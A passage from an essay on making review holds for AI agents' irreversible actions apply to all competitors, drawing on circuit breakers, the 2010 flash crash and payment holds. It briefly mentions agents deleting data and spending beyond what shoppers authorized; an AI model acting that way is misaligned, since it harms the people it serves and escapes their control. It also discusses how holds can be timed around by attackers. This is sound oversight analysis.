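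Nannini and colleagues have the same difficulty with live intervention. They list confirmation prompts and undo among the remedies for irreversible actions, but a prompt helps only if the person reads it, and undo can't help if the action is truly irreversible. Some of their examples are less final than they suggest, since a shop can often restore a database or recover a payment. Conversely, an employer can easily change a candidate's status from "rejected" back to "under review", but that does nothing for the candidate once someone else has the job.

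They also want a record of each action that includes the notice sent to the responsible person, the decision and the reason for it. They argue that without such records, a provider can't show that oversight took place. That is right, but a complete record doesn't mean the decision came in time. The log of the shop's two daily review sessions included a name, a time and a reason for every decision, but all the decisions came too late to change the outcome.

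## Making the cost of a pause fall on all competitors

A firm that holds its agent's work for review can lose business to a rival that doesn't. If every rival has to wait just as long, the firm loses no business to them by waiting.

### Two shops and one hold

Suppose two tool shops compete for builders' orders, and each has an agent that sends out price offers. A shop can release its offers at once or hold them for two hours while an employee checks them. Each shop earns €1,000 a day before subtracting the cost of mistakes and checking. The agent's mistakes cost €200 a day without a hold and €50 with one, and checking costs another €50. If only one shop holds its offers, the other shop's offers reach builders first, and that shop takes €300 of its competitor's daily profit.

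| | Shop B holds | Shop B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A holds** | A €900, B €900 | A €600, B €1,100 |
| **Shop A releases at once** | A €1,100, B €600 | A €800, B €800 |

A earns €200 more by releasing at once, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release at once and earn €800, although they would earn €900 if both held their offers. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

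Let H be what a hold saves the shop after the cost of checking, and S the profit that moves to a rival that doesn't wait. The shops are stuck when

0 < H < S

Here H is €100 and S is €300. A rule that makes both shops wait removes S, and each gains €100.

The dilemma disappears if mistakes cost the shop itself enough. If the hold prevented €400 of losses a day instead of €150, H would be €350, and each shop would hold its offers whatever the other did. But an owner can misjudge H. Knight Capital had to bear its own trading losses and still hadn't connected its limit to its trading system.

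Customers who pay for safety can also make a rule unnecessary. If a shop that holds its offers loses €300 of profit to faster competitors but gains €250 from builders tired of wrong prices, S is only €50 and holding pays. This works only if builders can tell which shops really check their offers.

If customers bear most of the harm, the shops have no shared interest in waiting. Suppose the shops pay for only €20 of the €150 in harm that the hold prevents. H is then −€30, so both shops earn more when neither holds, and they will probably oppose a rule. The case for a rule would rest on the harm to customers.

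The table also assumes that total sales stay the same, but some builders might buy nothing if every shop were slow. The two shops could agree to wait, but either could cheat unnoticed, and competition authorities might object to the agreement. Stock markets have avoided these problems with rules that bind everyone who trades.

### Halts for the whole market

In 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in one day, US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices fall too far. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading firms, describes the current triggers. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of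 20% ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

A central data service receives a new index value every second and compares it with the three triggers. When the index reaches a trigger, the service sends a message and the exchanges halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. Trading resumes with an auction for each security.

The futures exchange CME doesn't receive the halt message. In March 2020, its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute late. Around 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

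Separate rules cover individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a stock for five minutes, on all US markets at once, if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced these halts. According to the educational site Backpack Learn, the bands are 5% or 10%, depending on the stock, around a reference price that moves with the market. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

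The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but a circuit breaker isn't supposed to prevent a fall that the news justifies. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market. Quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. This is the view of firms that run or use the system, and prices might have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately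 after reopening, although buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest.

### Selling before the halt

Investors may sell now if they fear that a trading halt will stop them from selling for 15 minutes or until the next day. If many do, they push prices down faster and trigger the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that predicts the magnet effect and compared its predictions with trading in S&P 500 futures. They used data from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared a trigger, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This fits the magnet effect, but bad news can also cause heavy selling without a circuit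 breaker.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% trigger. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustment.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European markets. Trading became less aggressive as prices approached the trigger, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the trigger level. A study of March 2020 by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that traders held back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07%, then reversed before reaching 7%.

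March 2020 is a weak test of the magnet effect, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening and left little time for a rush beforehand. The European interruptions were also brief, while China's second trigger, at 7%, closed the market for the day. The effect therefore seems most likely when ordinary price swings come close to the trigger and the halt is long.

Agents' owners could have the same reason to hurry. If a bank held payments only when its fraud alarms reached a certain level, owners who saw the alarms rising would rush their payments through. If the hold always applied, rushing would not help them avoid it.

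### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. Their report focused on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in those 13 minutes. Investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 in all but bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the rest.

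In the half second before trading paused, sales of 1,100 E-mini contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points. Some of these sales came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a preset level, so each fall could trigger more selling. At 2:45:28, CME's system detected the rapid fall and paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

When trading resumed, there was less selling and more buying, and the price began to recover even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause gave everyone else's programs time to cancel orders or enter new ones, so it helped without anyone having to identify or stop the fund manager's program.

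CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, though it was judging its own system. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal. No one can know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing makes CME's explanation plausible. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

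The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, and some sold for as little as one cent. This was one reason for the uniform halts that the SEC approved the following month.

Five seconds was enough because programs were doing most of the trading. An employee can't review anything in that time, so a pause for people to review AI agents has to last minutes or hours.

### Taking away the reward for speed

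A halt stops a race temporarily, but some exchanges and economists have tried to make the race less profitable. The stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order and outgoing message by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. This gives IEX time to learn of a price change elsewhere before a faster trader can exploit its old price. The delay applies to all users, and CAIA, an association of investment professionals, notes that nobody can pay to avoid it.

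The SEC (2016) approved IEX as a national exchange despite complaints from competitors. According to the National Law Review, opponents argued that IEX's trading delay would make its prices out of date and create opportunities for manipulation. This mattered because other trading centres would have to honour those prices. The SEC decided to allow a delay if it was too short to impair "fair and efficient access" to an exchange's prices.

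Delaying all traders equally doesn't necessarily end their race for speed, because the first to enter the delay is still the first to leave it. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading? (2019)* tested this in a laboratory market. Participants spent as much on speed with an equal delay as with no delay, and spent less only when the delay was unequal.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a bigger change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so being first by a microsecond is enough to win. The exchange would instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them in one auction at a single price. If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, its lead matters only for news that arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the firms have to compete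 on price.

Their earlier draft shows how little the race for speed achieves. A new cable between New York and Chicago, built for an estimated $300 million, cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. Between 2005 and 2011, the median time traders had to profit from a price gap between two closely related investments fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds. The profit from each gap barely changed, so the spending had only raised the speed needed to win.

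The complaint about outdated prices applies to batch auctions too, since no new price appears between them. Budish and colleagues reply that waiting a fraction of a second does ordinary investors very little harm. A more serious problem is that if only one exchange adopts batch auctions, it may lose impatient traders to its rivals, so exchanges are in the same position as the two shops.

For AI agents, an equal delay has a different purpose, which is to give people time to catch mistakes without changing which shop comes first. It can do this without ending the race, but owners would still be tempted to skip checks before submission so that their agents could submit first. A supplier with 100 discounted drills could reduce that temptation by dividing them at noon among all the shops that ordered that morning, instead of giving them to the first agent to ask. The shops would then have until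 noon to check their orders.

### Delays set by whoever receives the action

A rule could set a minimum hold for certain irreversible actions, such as the first payment to a new account. The rule would be hard to enforce inside every owner's software, but the platform receiving the request could enforce it for everyone. A bank could hold the payment, an app store could hold a new version of an app, and a code host could hold the deletion of a project. An agent couldn't avoid the delay by running on different software, and its owner couldn't switch it off when busy.

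Sometimes the platform can delay only the final step. Railway keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent can keep working in the meantime, so no customer falls behind a competitor. Railway mainly has to store the data for longer. Payments are harder to delay, because a supplier may not ship an order until the money arrives.

A shared hold can also be longer than one an owner would choose alone. In the earlier example of how long to hold effects, a third hour prevented 25 cents of expected loss per action but cost 50 cents in delay. If 30 of those 50 cents came from business lost to faster rivals, a shared hold would reduce the cost to 20 cents and make the third hour worthwhile.

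In the two-shop example, a shop earns €900 if it checks its offers during a compulsory two-hour hold and €800 if it doesn't. Once neither shop can gain by being faster, checking is profitable, provided the shop bears enough of the cost of its own mistakes.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Without that information, the bank can't limit its holds to payments that went beyond the shopper's instructions. It could still hold payments by type or amount, which would also prevent an agent from avoiding the hold by posing as a person.

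PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. A minimum hold would fit under execution. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) also emphasizes who sent an agent and who takes responsibility for it. Clear liability could sometimes replace a compulsory hold. If owners had to pay for their agents' mistakes, H would rise, and more owners would choose to wait.

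The Legal Context Protocol, a new open standard, records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and pauses higher-risk choices until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. However, a travel company that adopts such a standard alone could lose bookings to one that doesn't ask for approval. Banks have the same problem with holds, since customers in a hurry could move to a bank without them. A regulator or a payment network that covers all the banks would have to set the minimum hold.

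### Sharing reports of failures

If Railway had been required to investigate the earlier deletion reported on its forum and to warn its customers, PocketOS might have moved its backups in time.

A firm that publishes its agents' failures looks less reliable than a rival that hides them, even if the rival has had more failures. Requiring every firm to report removes that disadvantage, and publishing reports without naming the firm can too. A useful report would include what the agent did, which tool it used, how long the problem took to detect and whether the attempt to undo the action worked. With many such reports, a bank could base the length of a hold on how long owners take to notice bad payments.

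Exchanges already cooperate in a similar way. As the March 2020 halts approached, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators and kept it open until all trading had resumed. The exchanges later combined their data to judge whether the triggers were right. The data services also run joint tests of the halts four times a year.

### Where a shared delay does harm

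If shop A has to wait and a foreign shop B does not, A again earns €600 and B earns €1,100, as in the top right of the table. A hold set by the receiving platform helps, because a foreign agent that pays into a domestic bank has to wait too, but it has no effect when both the agent and the platform are abroad. A short hold on a few dangerous actions would drive away less business than a long hold on every action.

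A shared delay can slow down people who need to repair damage quickly. Cancelling a payment or withdrawing an agent's access should never have to wait. Exempting these actions is fairly safe because the platform can verify what they do. Exempting urgent software fixes is riskier, since an attacker can call malicious code a fix, and a genuine security update can be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was.

Suppose one software update in 1,000 is malicious and would do €1 million of harm, and a two-hour hold catches half of the malicious updates. The hold then prevents an average of €500 of harm per update. Suppose also that one update in 100 would stop an attack that costs €20,000 an hour. Delaying these fixes then costs an average of €400 per update, so the hold is barely worthwhile. It would do more harm than good if such attacks cost €26,000 an hour. Sending urgent fixes to a small group of users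 first may work better than holding them back from everyone.

If a rule that applies to all competitors is badly chosen, it affects them all at once. On 27 October 1997, US circuit breakers halted trading after a fall of only about 4.5%, because the triggers were fixed numbers of points and the index had risen since they were set. Prices kept falling after the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. The exchanges then raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9% without reaching the 10% trigger, so the exchanges lowered the triggers.

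A shared rule can also depend on a single component. Every US stock exchange relies on the same S&P 500 calculation to trigger a market-wide halt, so a serious error in it could halt the whole market by mistake or prevent a halt that was needed. The MWCB Working Group recommended that an independent organization run a second calculation. If all banks used the same program to decide which payments to hold, an attacker who found a way past it could get past every bank. Rules for agents could set a common minimum hold but let each bank and owner choose their own checks.

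Even holds of the same length for everyone can cause problems. If every hold lasts two hours, an attacker can send payments at 3 a.m. and expect them to clear at 5 a.m., before most reviewers start work. If a price change prompts thousands of agents to act at once, their held actions will all take effect two hours later. Banks could release these actions gradually, and owners could extend the hold at night.
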